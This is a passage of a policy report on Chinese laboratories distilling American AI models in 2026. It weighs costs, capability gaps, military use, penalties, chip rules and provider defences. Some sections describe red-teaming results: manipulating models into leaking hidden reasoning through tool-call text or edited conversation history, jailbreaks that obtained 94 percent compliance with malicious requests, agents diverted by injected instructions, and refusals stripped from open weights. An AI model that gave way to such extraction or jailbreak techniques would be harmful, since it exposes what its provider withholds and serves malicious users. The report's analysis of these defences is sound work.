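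Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to distillation, and a developer can use both. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every model they tested, and that using both did best. One reason to combine them, according to *NaturalThoughts*, is that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do, while a teacher's solutions can show it new ways of reasoning to practise. The combination does not always beat reinforcement learning alone. When Ma combined fine-tuning on Flash's solutions with rewards for working programs, the student never scored much above 9 points. Reinforcement learning alone had taken it past 10 with less than half as much training data as the fine-tuning used.

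### What 13 million answers would cost

MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count. The cost of such a collection is

exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token.

Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges or the price MiniMax paid. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and the table also includes a shorter length of 2,000. The assumed price in the table is $15 or $25 per million tokens, within the range that American companies charge for the output of strong models.

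| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26 billion | $390,000 | $650,000 |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | $1.95 million | $3.25 million |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | $4.9 million | $8.1 million |

These figures may be too high, because providers charge less for prompt text than for answers. But they leave out a reseller's profit and the staff who write prompts and filter answers. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run today at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most expensive collection in the table would add about 4 percent to the cost of a $200 million run, which is at the low end of that range.

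DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would have cost much less, at $22,500 if each used 10,000 tokens priced at $15 per million. On these assumptions, adding DeepSeek's purchases from Anthropic would hardly change its published training cost of $5.6 million. That figure also omits a larger expense, which is what the teacher model's owner spent to develop the abilities behind the answers. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

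The distiller must still train its own model, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. Distilling R1 improved scores on the MATH test as much as at least a hundredfold increase in pretraining would, but on GPQA the gain matched only a few-fold increase. Olmo 3, an American open model trained with distillation among other methods, beat similar models while using a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation makes a laboratory's computing several times more effective across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times.

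That would be a large benefit but still leave a gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made a company's chips three times as productive, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to slightly more than threefold.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, was the strongest open-weight model in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

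Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking skills.

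The measured gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Companies can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so some of the apparent catching up may reflect that preparation. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this problem because their developers choose which skills to copy.

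These lags don't show how much distillation contributed. Moonshot's three-month lead over Amazon, for example, could come from differences in the companies' staff, methods or priorities. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several other things that Chinese developers get from the United States, including smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and returning researchers. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is easier to stop than the others.

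In its April memorandum, the White House said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Such exceptions are possible because a student model can keep learning after distillation. They also make it harder to attribute all of the student's abilities to the teacher.

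### Whether distillation is the main reason

CNAS gives several reasons to think distillation greatly improves Chinese models, besides the companies' willingness to do it. It cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. CNAS adds that China has few companies selling expert-written data or practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so its developers may depend on American models for both.

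That dependence might not last if the supply of answers stopped. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra suspects that Chinese laboratories distill because it is much cheaper than paying people, and that a domestic data industry could grow quickly if they needed one. According to the post, distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and the big improvements come afterwards.

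Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. In August 2026 he wrote that it helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and needs a first set of good solutions. Reinforcement learning then requires the model to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher model cannot supply. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A teacher can grade them, as DeepSeek had Claude do, but Lambert doubts that this helps much, and he thinks a model like Fable would be too expensive to use as a grader.

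Lambert also disputes the best-known accusation. Given the timing and how long training usually takes, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, although it could help later models. A month later, the security agencies alleged that Moonshot had taken significant amounts of data from Fable 5 for K3. Lambert had not seen their evidence, but both could be right, because Moonshot could have taken the data without it making much difference to K3.

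The public evidence better supports the two people who called distillation one factor than the US official who called it the main one. Epoch AI's estimate is large enough for distillation to be important, and the experiments show big gains in particular skills. But most of those gains depend on the distiller's own model and further training. The official may have classified evidence that supports the stronger claim.

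Training the same model with and without American answers would settle the question, but outsiders cannot run that test. Researchers could still narrow the range of estimates with a smaller experiment, using three copies of an open-weight model with 30 billion to 100 billion parameters. One copy would learn from Claude's answers, one from the answers of the best open-weight teacher, and one from neither. All three would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the researchers would compare them on secret tests. If the first two copies scored the same, access to Claude would offer no advantage over using the open-weight teacher.

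If Anthropic has kept MiniMax's exchanges, it could run a more realistic experiment by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the answers MiniMax collected. CNAS recommends controlled experiments with different methods and model sizes, but warns that the results might not hold for the largest training runs.

### Military use

There is good evidence that China's armed forces want and use Chinese AI models. Some of it comes from the study of more than 9,000 procurement requests that IAPS cited. CSET also analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts, according to Khawam in Just Security, and found that China's policy of joining civilian and military development gives commercial technology a regular route into the armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that studies China, has documented dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models.

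The procurement requests date from 2023 and 2024, before R1 and mostly before the distillation campaigns that the security agencies allege. They show that the military wanted AI, including DeepSeek's models, but they are too early to show that it received abilities copied from American models. Jamestown's contracts are more relevant because they name DeepSeek, but they do not show whether the buyers needed a skill that DeepSeek had learned from Claude or GPT.

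The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, provides a more direct link. It describes a deliberate effort to copy the step-by-step reasoning of the leading models and finds that some researchers were also working on ways to avoid detection. Much of the work came from people affiliated with the armed forces, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the Jamestown Foundation, distilled models are already in use, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations. However, proposals in academic papers may never become working systems.

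The harm from distillation also depends on what the Chinese military could use without it. Anyone can download Ergo, which was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. If K3.1 Pro owed its entire lead to distillation, the military would gain about three months of progress in general ability by downloading it instead of Ergo. Distillation would add less if other methods produced part of the lead or if an undistilled Chinese model was better than Ergo. It could add more to a particular skill, such as hacking, and three months matter more when models improve quickly. But this comparison suggests that distillation gives the Chinese military access to AI abilities months sooner, rather than abilities it could not otherwise get.

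A better study would start with contracts that name both the model and the task it will perform. Researchers could test that model on the task against the best model known to have been trained without answers from American models. This would show whether copied abilities improve anything the military has bought. The most sensitive contracts are probably secret, so intelligence agencies could do this better than outsiders.

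### Lost safeguards

Distillation can copy a skill without copying the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests. A distiller who asks for code mostly gets code, so the saved answers contain few refusals. The student will refuse dangerous requests only if its own developer trains it to.

Khawam cites research suggesting that distillation can also weaken the safety training a student already has. The student's safety scores in the Shanghai experiment were mixed, and training on human-written mathematics solutions might have had the same effect. A small piece of evidence also suggests that a teacher's restrictions do not carry over automatically. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post on the forum Hacker News, reports that an American model trained on DeepSeek's outputs did not pick up its political censorship.

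The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The center did not test what caused these differences. DeepSeek's models may have lost safeguards through distillation, or the company may have put less effort into safety training.

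Publishing a model's weights removes safeguards more reliably than distillation does. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, just as a thief could with stolen weights. This applies to both Ergo and Kimi. Distillation makes the problem worse only by making the published model more capable.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that Z.AI's GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The danger came from a capable model that anyone could download, and it would have been the same if Z.AI had developed all of GLM's skills without American help.

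Moonshot has been accused of covert distillation, but its handling of K3.1 Pro is evidence that not all Chinese developers ignore such dangers. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Removing material from training is a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who wants the missing skill has to find the material and train the model on it.

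The protection was modest, however. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 percent on the same test, so the new model was much better at hacking even after the removal. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so it could not monitor how people used them. One company's decision about one release is weak evidence of what Z.AI or DeepSeek will do.

An experiment could separate the effects of distillation from those of open release and safety training. Researchers would start with two copies of the same model and teach both the same programming skills, one from Claude's answers and the other from solutions written by people. They would test how often each copy refused dangerous requests, give both the same safety training, and test them again. A separate team would then get both sets of weights and try to remove the refusals, and the researchers would measure how much work that took. If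 the distilled copy refused less often even after the safety training, distillation would be a danger in itself. If the two copies behaved alike and their refusals were equally easy to remove, stopping distillation would do little to preserve safeguards.

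## Whether penalties, technical defences or chip controls work best

By late 2026, three measures against the accused Chinese developers were in force. BIS had put one of the developers, Z.AI, on the Entity List. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models' reasoning harder to extract, and the Commerce Department had restricted the renting of American chips in other countries. Only the companies' defences targeted distillation itself. In the inequality that describes when copying is worthwhile, a penalty raises the expected cost, while defences and chip controls reduce the gain.

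### Z.AI as a test of penalties

BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling American models as late as mid-2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu distilled the hacking capabilities of leading American models.

If the advisory is right, a listing does not stop a laboratory from distilling, at least when officials impose it for another reason. They imposed this one over help to the Chinese military. A listing restricts supplies such as chips, but a distiller needs only text from an API.

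It is harder to tell whether the listing hurt Z.AI. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it was listed. Moonshot faced the same restriction and was still unlisted in April, when the House Select Committee asked BIS to consider listing it. The government accuses both companies of distillation, so comparing them does not show that the listing made a difference. A proper test would compare how much Z.AI distilled before and after its listing in January 2025.

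The listing also left open an easy way around the chip restrictions. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese laboratory that could not import certain chips could therefore use them in a Malaysian data center. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Z.AI's plans who said that new American limits on computing could delay the company's next model into 2027. If so, Z.AI probably still depended on American chips 22 months after BIS listed it.

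BIS has tried to close a similar route inside China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences to sell some advanced chips there. The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties, including companies on the Entity List, cannot use the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company with licensed chips would have to turn away Z.AI, but not necessarily an unlisted rival. Being listed could therefore be a real disadvantage, although the rule relies on a Chinese company to enforce an American blacklist against a Chinese customer.

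A listing does more damage to a laboratory that needs American partners. Khawam writes in Just Security that cloud providers, API resellers and platforms that host models would have to screen for the laboratory. A listing does not forbid Americans to invest in it, but full sanctions would, and they would also interfere with its payments, hosting and licensing agreements. Full sanctions would threaten a laboratory that wants foreign customers and investors much more than another restriction on chips would.

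Penalties also come too late to stop abilities from spreading. Khawam cites research by the Taiwanese Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that a few laboratories extract abilities and others pick them up from published techniques and open weights. If BIS listed Moonshot tomorrow, a company that had already built on its Kimi models would keep the abilities it had gained.

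### How OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models' reasoning

Technical defences act before a model's answers leave the provider. The most recent ones protect the hidden reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A provider can't simply delete this reasoning, because a model working on a long task may need to refer back to it. Distillers therefore try to make the model repeat it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation of this kind that began in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce reasoning OpenAI meant to withhold. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

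In July, Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning. OpenAI has now reported a coordinated effort to get it, as Lambert suspected. That disclosure weakens this part of Sokhansanj's case.

In November, OpenAI set out its response in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Some of the defences protect individual requests and responses, and others help investigators find and shut down whole campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the first kind. When a model uses an outside tool, such as a search engine, it writes an instruction that passes through the customer's software, and a manipulated model might put its private reasoning in that instruction. OpenAI now scans these instructions before releasing them. It also ties stored reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a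 customer edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed, so the customer can't change the context and then ask the model to explain its earlier reasoning.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The table shows what 800,000 pieces of reasoning would cost a distiller at these rates, assuming that each attempt uses 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, or 15 cents. Epoch AI considers that many examples enough to distill R1 into a smaller model.

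| Model | Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost per success | Cost of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | About 2 | $0.28 | $222,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500 | $75 | $60 million |

Sixty million dollars is a serious expense even for a company that can afford a frontier training run. The distiller would also have to make 400 million attempts, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice. But a distiller interested in one narrow skill might need only 1,000 good solutions, which would cost $75,000.

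The tests also cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought of, so a new attack could push the success rate back up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after the July campaign began, yet more than half the tests still extracted its reasoning. This supports Fedasiuk's complaint that the companies' APIs are porous.

Distillers can also work without the hidden reasoning. O'Shei reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, students given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. That is a good reason to hide the reasoning, but summaries and final answers may still be useful. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and reword sensitive questions, and it did not need to see Claude's hidden reasoning for either task.

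On 12 October, Anthropic announced new restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The company said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens as a result, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Unlike OpenAI's test results, Anthropic's figure describes what real distillers obtained. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers learned to pass for ordinary customers, the defences would look more effective than they were. Anthropic itself describes the evidence as early.

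The range from 90 to 99 percent is also wide. At the lower of Lambert's two estimates, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have contained 130 billion tokens. A 90 percent cut would leave 13 billion, more than three times the 4 billion in Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.3 billion, less than Epoch AI's estimate.

Technical defences can also harm honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent, but notes that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request that it blocks. At that rate, a business sending a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model is working on its own, because the reasoning is often the first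 sign that it has gone off course. Providers could show the full reasoning to customers whose identities they have verified, but smaller customers might find the checks burdensome.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best evidence that these defences have slowed a Chinese laboratory is the Reuters story of 26 November. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but two people familiar with the matter said it had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

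All of this comes from anonymous sources, and only one person gave the explanation for the delay. But that explanation is awkward for Z.AI, because American models' safeguards would not delay a laboratory that didn't rely on those models. An insider who wanted to save face could have blamed the chip restrictions alone.

The timing also fits Anthropic's defences, which came into use in the months before October, when Z.AI would have been preparing data for a November release. It fits OpenAI's defences less well, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November, too late to explain much of the delay. However, OpenAI may have introduced some protections earlier.

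Z.AI may also have had trouble with the size of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which the company based GLM-5.4. Developers often have problems when they first train a much larger model. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm that, Z.AI has found a way to improve its models while GLM-5.5 is delayed.

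Reuters goes further, saying that the American companies' efforts have slowed Chinese AI development. One model running behind schedule partly because of those efforts is not enough evidence for that claim. The claim would be stronger if several laboratories fell behind in the skills they had been copying, such as agentic coding, but kept their pace in others.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

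In mid-November BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they can't import. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Under the rule's text, the restriction depends on where the customer is based, though *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

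The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers networked to work as a unit count together. The firm adds that an operator also needs a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

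Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The limit on remote access exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, so a Chinese retailer could keep renting chips in Singapore to suggest products to its customers.

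The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days before the announcement, Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay over Megaspeed.

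Under its text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, though an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), gives the date as 16 November. Data centers that already served Chinese companies then had 90 days to obtain a licence, so they could legally continue until mid-February 2027. In early December it was too soon to observe most of the rule's effects.

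The rule partly fits both sides of the debate over whether to enforce existing law or make new rules. It places new duties on American chipmakers and foreign data centers, but the Commerce Department issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Congress did not have to pass anything. The department skipped the usual period of public comment beforehand. The public could comment until 19 January 2027, after the rule was in force.

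CNAS had wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act so that BIS could control the use of American chips in places like Malaysia. The House has passed a bill on remote access, but BIS issued a rule before the Senate acted. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental service, and Wiley notes that BIS's old position on cloud computing survives in a narrower form. A statute would still be harder to undo. A later administration could rescind the new restrictions, just as this rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide limits on chips and model weights that the Biden administration published in January 2025. Data center operators may also challenge the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable".

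People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's usual six months between major releases could become a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power overseas. The rule may not cut off all access, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case and smaller rentals remain legal. A laboratory could also rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could use the sites to run finished models or conduct separate experiments.

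### What each measure can do

Moonshot's forecast describes the largest effect anyone has publicly attributed to these measures, but that effect had not yet happened. Z.AI's delay is smaller and has already happened, though only one anonymous person attributes it to the defences. The government has not yet penalized any laboratory for distillation, and in DeepSeek's case it chose not to act, so supporters of penalties have neither a predicted effect nor an observed one to cite.

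Chip controls slow honest and dishonest laboratories alike. A company that stopped distilling would get no more chips for it, so the controls give it no reason to stop and, as Sun argues, may even give it a reason to distill more. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and distillation makes each one three times as productive, which is within the range Epoch AI considers plausible. The laboratory then gets as much done as one with 300 chips that does not distill. Taking away half its chips reduces that to 150, ending distillation reduces it to 100, and doing both reduces it to 50. In this example, technical defences that end distillation do more than the chip controls. If distillation multiplied productivity by only 1.5, the chip controls would do more, leaving the equivalent of 75 chips instead of 100.

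Technical defences have the strongest evidence behind them as a way to reduce distillation, and the companies could introduce them within months without permission from Washington. Chip controls would probably do more to slow Chinese AI as a whole, because a laboratory needs chips whatever data it trains on. Penalties could add an incentive to stop that neither offers, because the government can lift them once a laboratory stops distilling. They would also work better alongside good defences, because a smaller penalty would be enough to deter a laboratory that gains less from each distillation campaign.

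### Why companies share little threat information

When one provider makes its model harder to copy, distillers can turn to another's, for example from Claude to GPT, Gemini or Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their defences in general terms, and competitors can adopt them. But if a company published the payment details and account patterns of a network it was tracking, the network's operators would change them, so companies have to exchange that kind of information privately and quickly.

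Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies have coordinated to some extent on distillation. But Khawam cites an April Bloomberg report that companies shared only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

Antitrust law makes companies careful about sharing information with competitors, because competitors can use it to fix prices or shut others out. Two AI companies that agreed to refuse the same customer might appear to be colluding, even if both believed the customer was a front for MiniMax. Khawam thinks sharing narrow security information would probably be legal. Courts would judge it under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But that judgment depends on the details of each arrangement, so a cautious company lawyer will tend to delay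 or limit what engineers send to a competitor.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that antitrust law should not prevent the sharing of legitimate cybersecurity information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made this a legal exemption. Khawam recommends the same sequence for distillation, with guidance from the two agencies first and then a statute, so that a future administration could not easily withdraw the protection.

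The 2015 act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Khawam suggested that Congress add AI security when renewing it. Renewal without that addition would leave some doubt about what the act covers, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. Inventing customers and evading bans goes well beyond breaking terms, but a provider often has to decide whether to warn a competitor before it knows which kind of conduct it is seeing.

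The White House promised in its April memorandum to help AI companies coordinate with one another. The model theft bill would create a confidential channel only between companies and the government. Khawam's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a new statement covering distillation.

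## How the White House and Congress have weighed the options

In memorandum NSTM-4, the White House promised to help AI companies coordinate. Michael Kratsios issued it on 23 April 2026, the day after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model theft bill, according to Just Security. The administration has since accused Chinese laboratories by name and threatened them with sanctions, but by 8 December it appeared not to have listed, sanctioned or indicted anyone for distillation.

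### What NSTM-4 told agencies to do

According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Kratsios used the memorandum to tell the heads of federal departments and agencies to share intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns with American developers, help those developers strengthen their defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Only the third task could lead to penalties, and it doesn't require agencies to impose any.

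The memorandum covers "adversarial distillation" rather than all distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes its target as campaigns that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract abilities from frontier models. In July, Kratsios wrote on X that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", Axios reported. An official who followed this distinction between adversarial and legitimate distillation would consider first how a laboratory obtained a model's answers and then how it used them.

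NSTM-4 has little legal force. It is a policy statement, not an executive order or a regulation, and the White House announced no sanctions or Entity List additions with it. Defense One (2026) pointed out that Kratsios named no companies in it, although Anthropic had publicly named three in February. IAPS wanted the White House to add specific accountability mechanisms and to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The November limits on rented chips partly meet the second request, but they apply to Chinese companies whether or not those companies distill.

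AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) described the memorandum as a promise of tough action. The Next Web was more cautious, because Kratsios had issued it three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing. The memorandum might have been the start of an enforcement campaign or a bargaining position. The second explanation fits the following seven months better, although officials could be preparing cases they have not announced.

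### The listings held back for the trade truce

The administration had already passed up one chance to punish DeepSeek. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding it to the Entity List, which normally leads to a listing, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies that officials considered national security risks. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 17 June that the administration had held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing.

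A senior State Department official had publicly accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and distillation was not the main part of the public case against the company. If the Commerce Department had listed DeepSeek on those grounds, other laboratories would have learned little about the penalty for distilling American models, and DeepSeek could not have gotten off the list just by ending distillation. The decision not to list DeepSeek is still good evidence of the administration's priorities, because officials had reached a finding on security and the White House judged that the downsides of acting on it were too great.

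The same department acted faster against an American company when it restricted Anthropic's models that June. The order disrupted Anthropic's business but gave Beijing no obvious reason to retaliate.

U.S. Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, Reuters reported in November, but neither government has announced an agreement on it. Later in July, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to stop threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions. It called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony" and said they had no factual or legal grounds, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September, after the joint advisory, the ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers.

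Diplomacy continued despite the dispute. Less than two weeks after the ministry's September warning, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officials could use the channel to talk about dangerous models, but it would not by itself settle who may train a model on another model's answers.

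Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It lists larger Chinese purchases of American farm products among the outcomes, but nothing on distillation. The leaders also discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions, though China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) says the meeting ended with no tariff changes. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

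The United States does not appear to have gained anything on distillation by holding back, since no Chinese concession on the issue has become public. A threat to list DeepSeek might have been useful in a negotiation, because China wants Washington to take more than 1,000 of its companies off such lists. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits in general. The administration's restraint may have helped in other ways, for example by keeping rare earth minerals flowing to American factories.

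Events in the autumn also suggest that the truce could survive some penalties. On 19 October, a month before the Shenzhen summit, the State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up and four investors over the files stolen from Google. In the week of the summit, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips. China objected to the October sanctions, but Xi met Trump and agreed to keep the truce.

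That doesn't prove the administration could safely have listed DeepSeek. The five sanctioned entities were small compared with China's leading AI laboratories. The chip rule was a larger step, but it did not single out a well-known company. China may also retaliate later, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new chip limits among the threats to the truce. The Commerce Department could reduce the risk by listing one or two laboratories for distillation instead of the whole group of more than 100 companies. It would then learn how China responds to a narrow penalty, and the laboratories would know what they were penalized for.

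### Sanctions and American users of open models

In the week after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made similar claims of intellectual property theft. Bessent made the clearest threat, writing that if Chinese companies' covert distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

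The officials had to make this threat without seeming to attack open models like Kimi K3, which American businesses were increasingly choosing because they cost less. A sanction on Moonshot would punish the company for how it got its training data, but it would also affect Americans who had only downloaded the model.

Full sanctions would disrupt American businesses that use Moonshot's K3 model more than adding the company to the Entity List would. Axios reported that the administration had earlier considered listing Chinese AI laboratories because of risks from open-source models, and that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Formally, the list controls what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it. A business that had already downloaded K3 could probably keep running it on its own computers. But it might need a licence to send Moonshot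 technical data or help it fix the software, and a cautious legal department might tell engineers to drop the model.

The earlier discussions also make it harder for the administration to send a clear message. If officials first wanted to list Chinese laboratories for releasing open models, and now propose to list them for distilling, a laboratory may doubt that giving up distillation would spare it. Beijing can also more easily call the theft charge an excuse for suppressing competitors. To address both problems, the Commerce Department could state in the listing that the laboratory was listed for using false accounts, and that developers may still publish their weights.

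In the same week, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in a joint evaluation that K3 was significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. This weakens the argument that the government had to act against K3 at once, before settling how to protect American users, though it has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied Fable. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking, so the argument for waiting may not hold for many more releases.

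### How much proof to show, and when

The government has acted fastest when it only had to make an accusation. Kratsios accused Moonshot about a week after it released K3, and the joint advisory followed seven weeks later. Neither came with much public explanation of how investigators had traced the requests.

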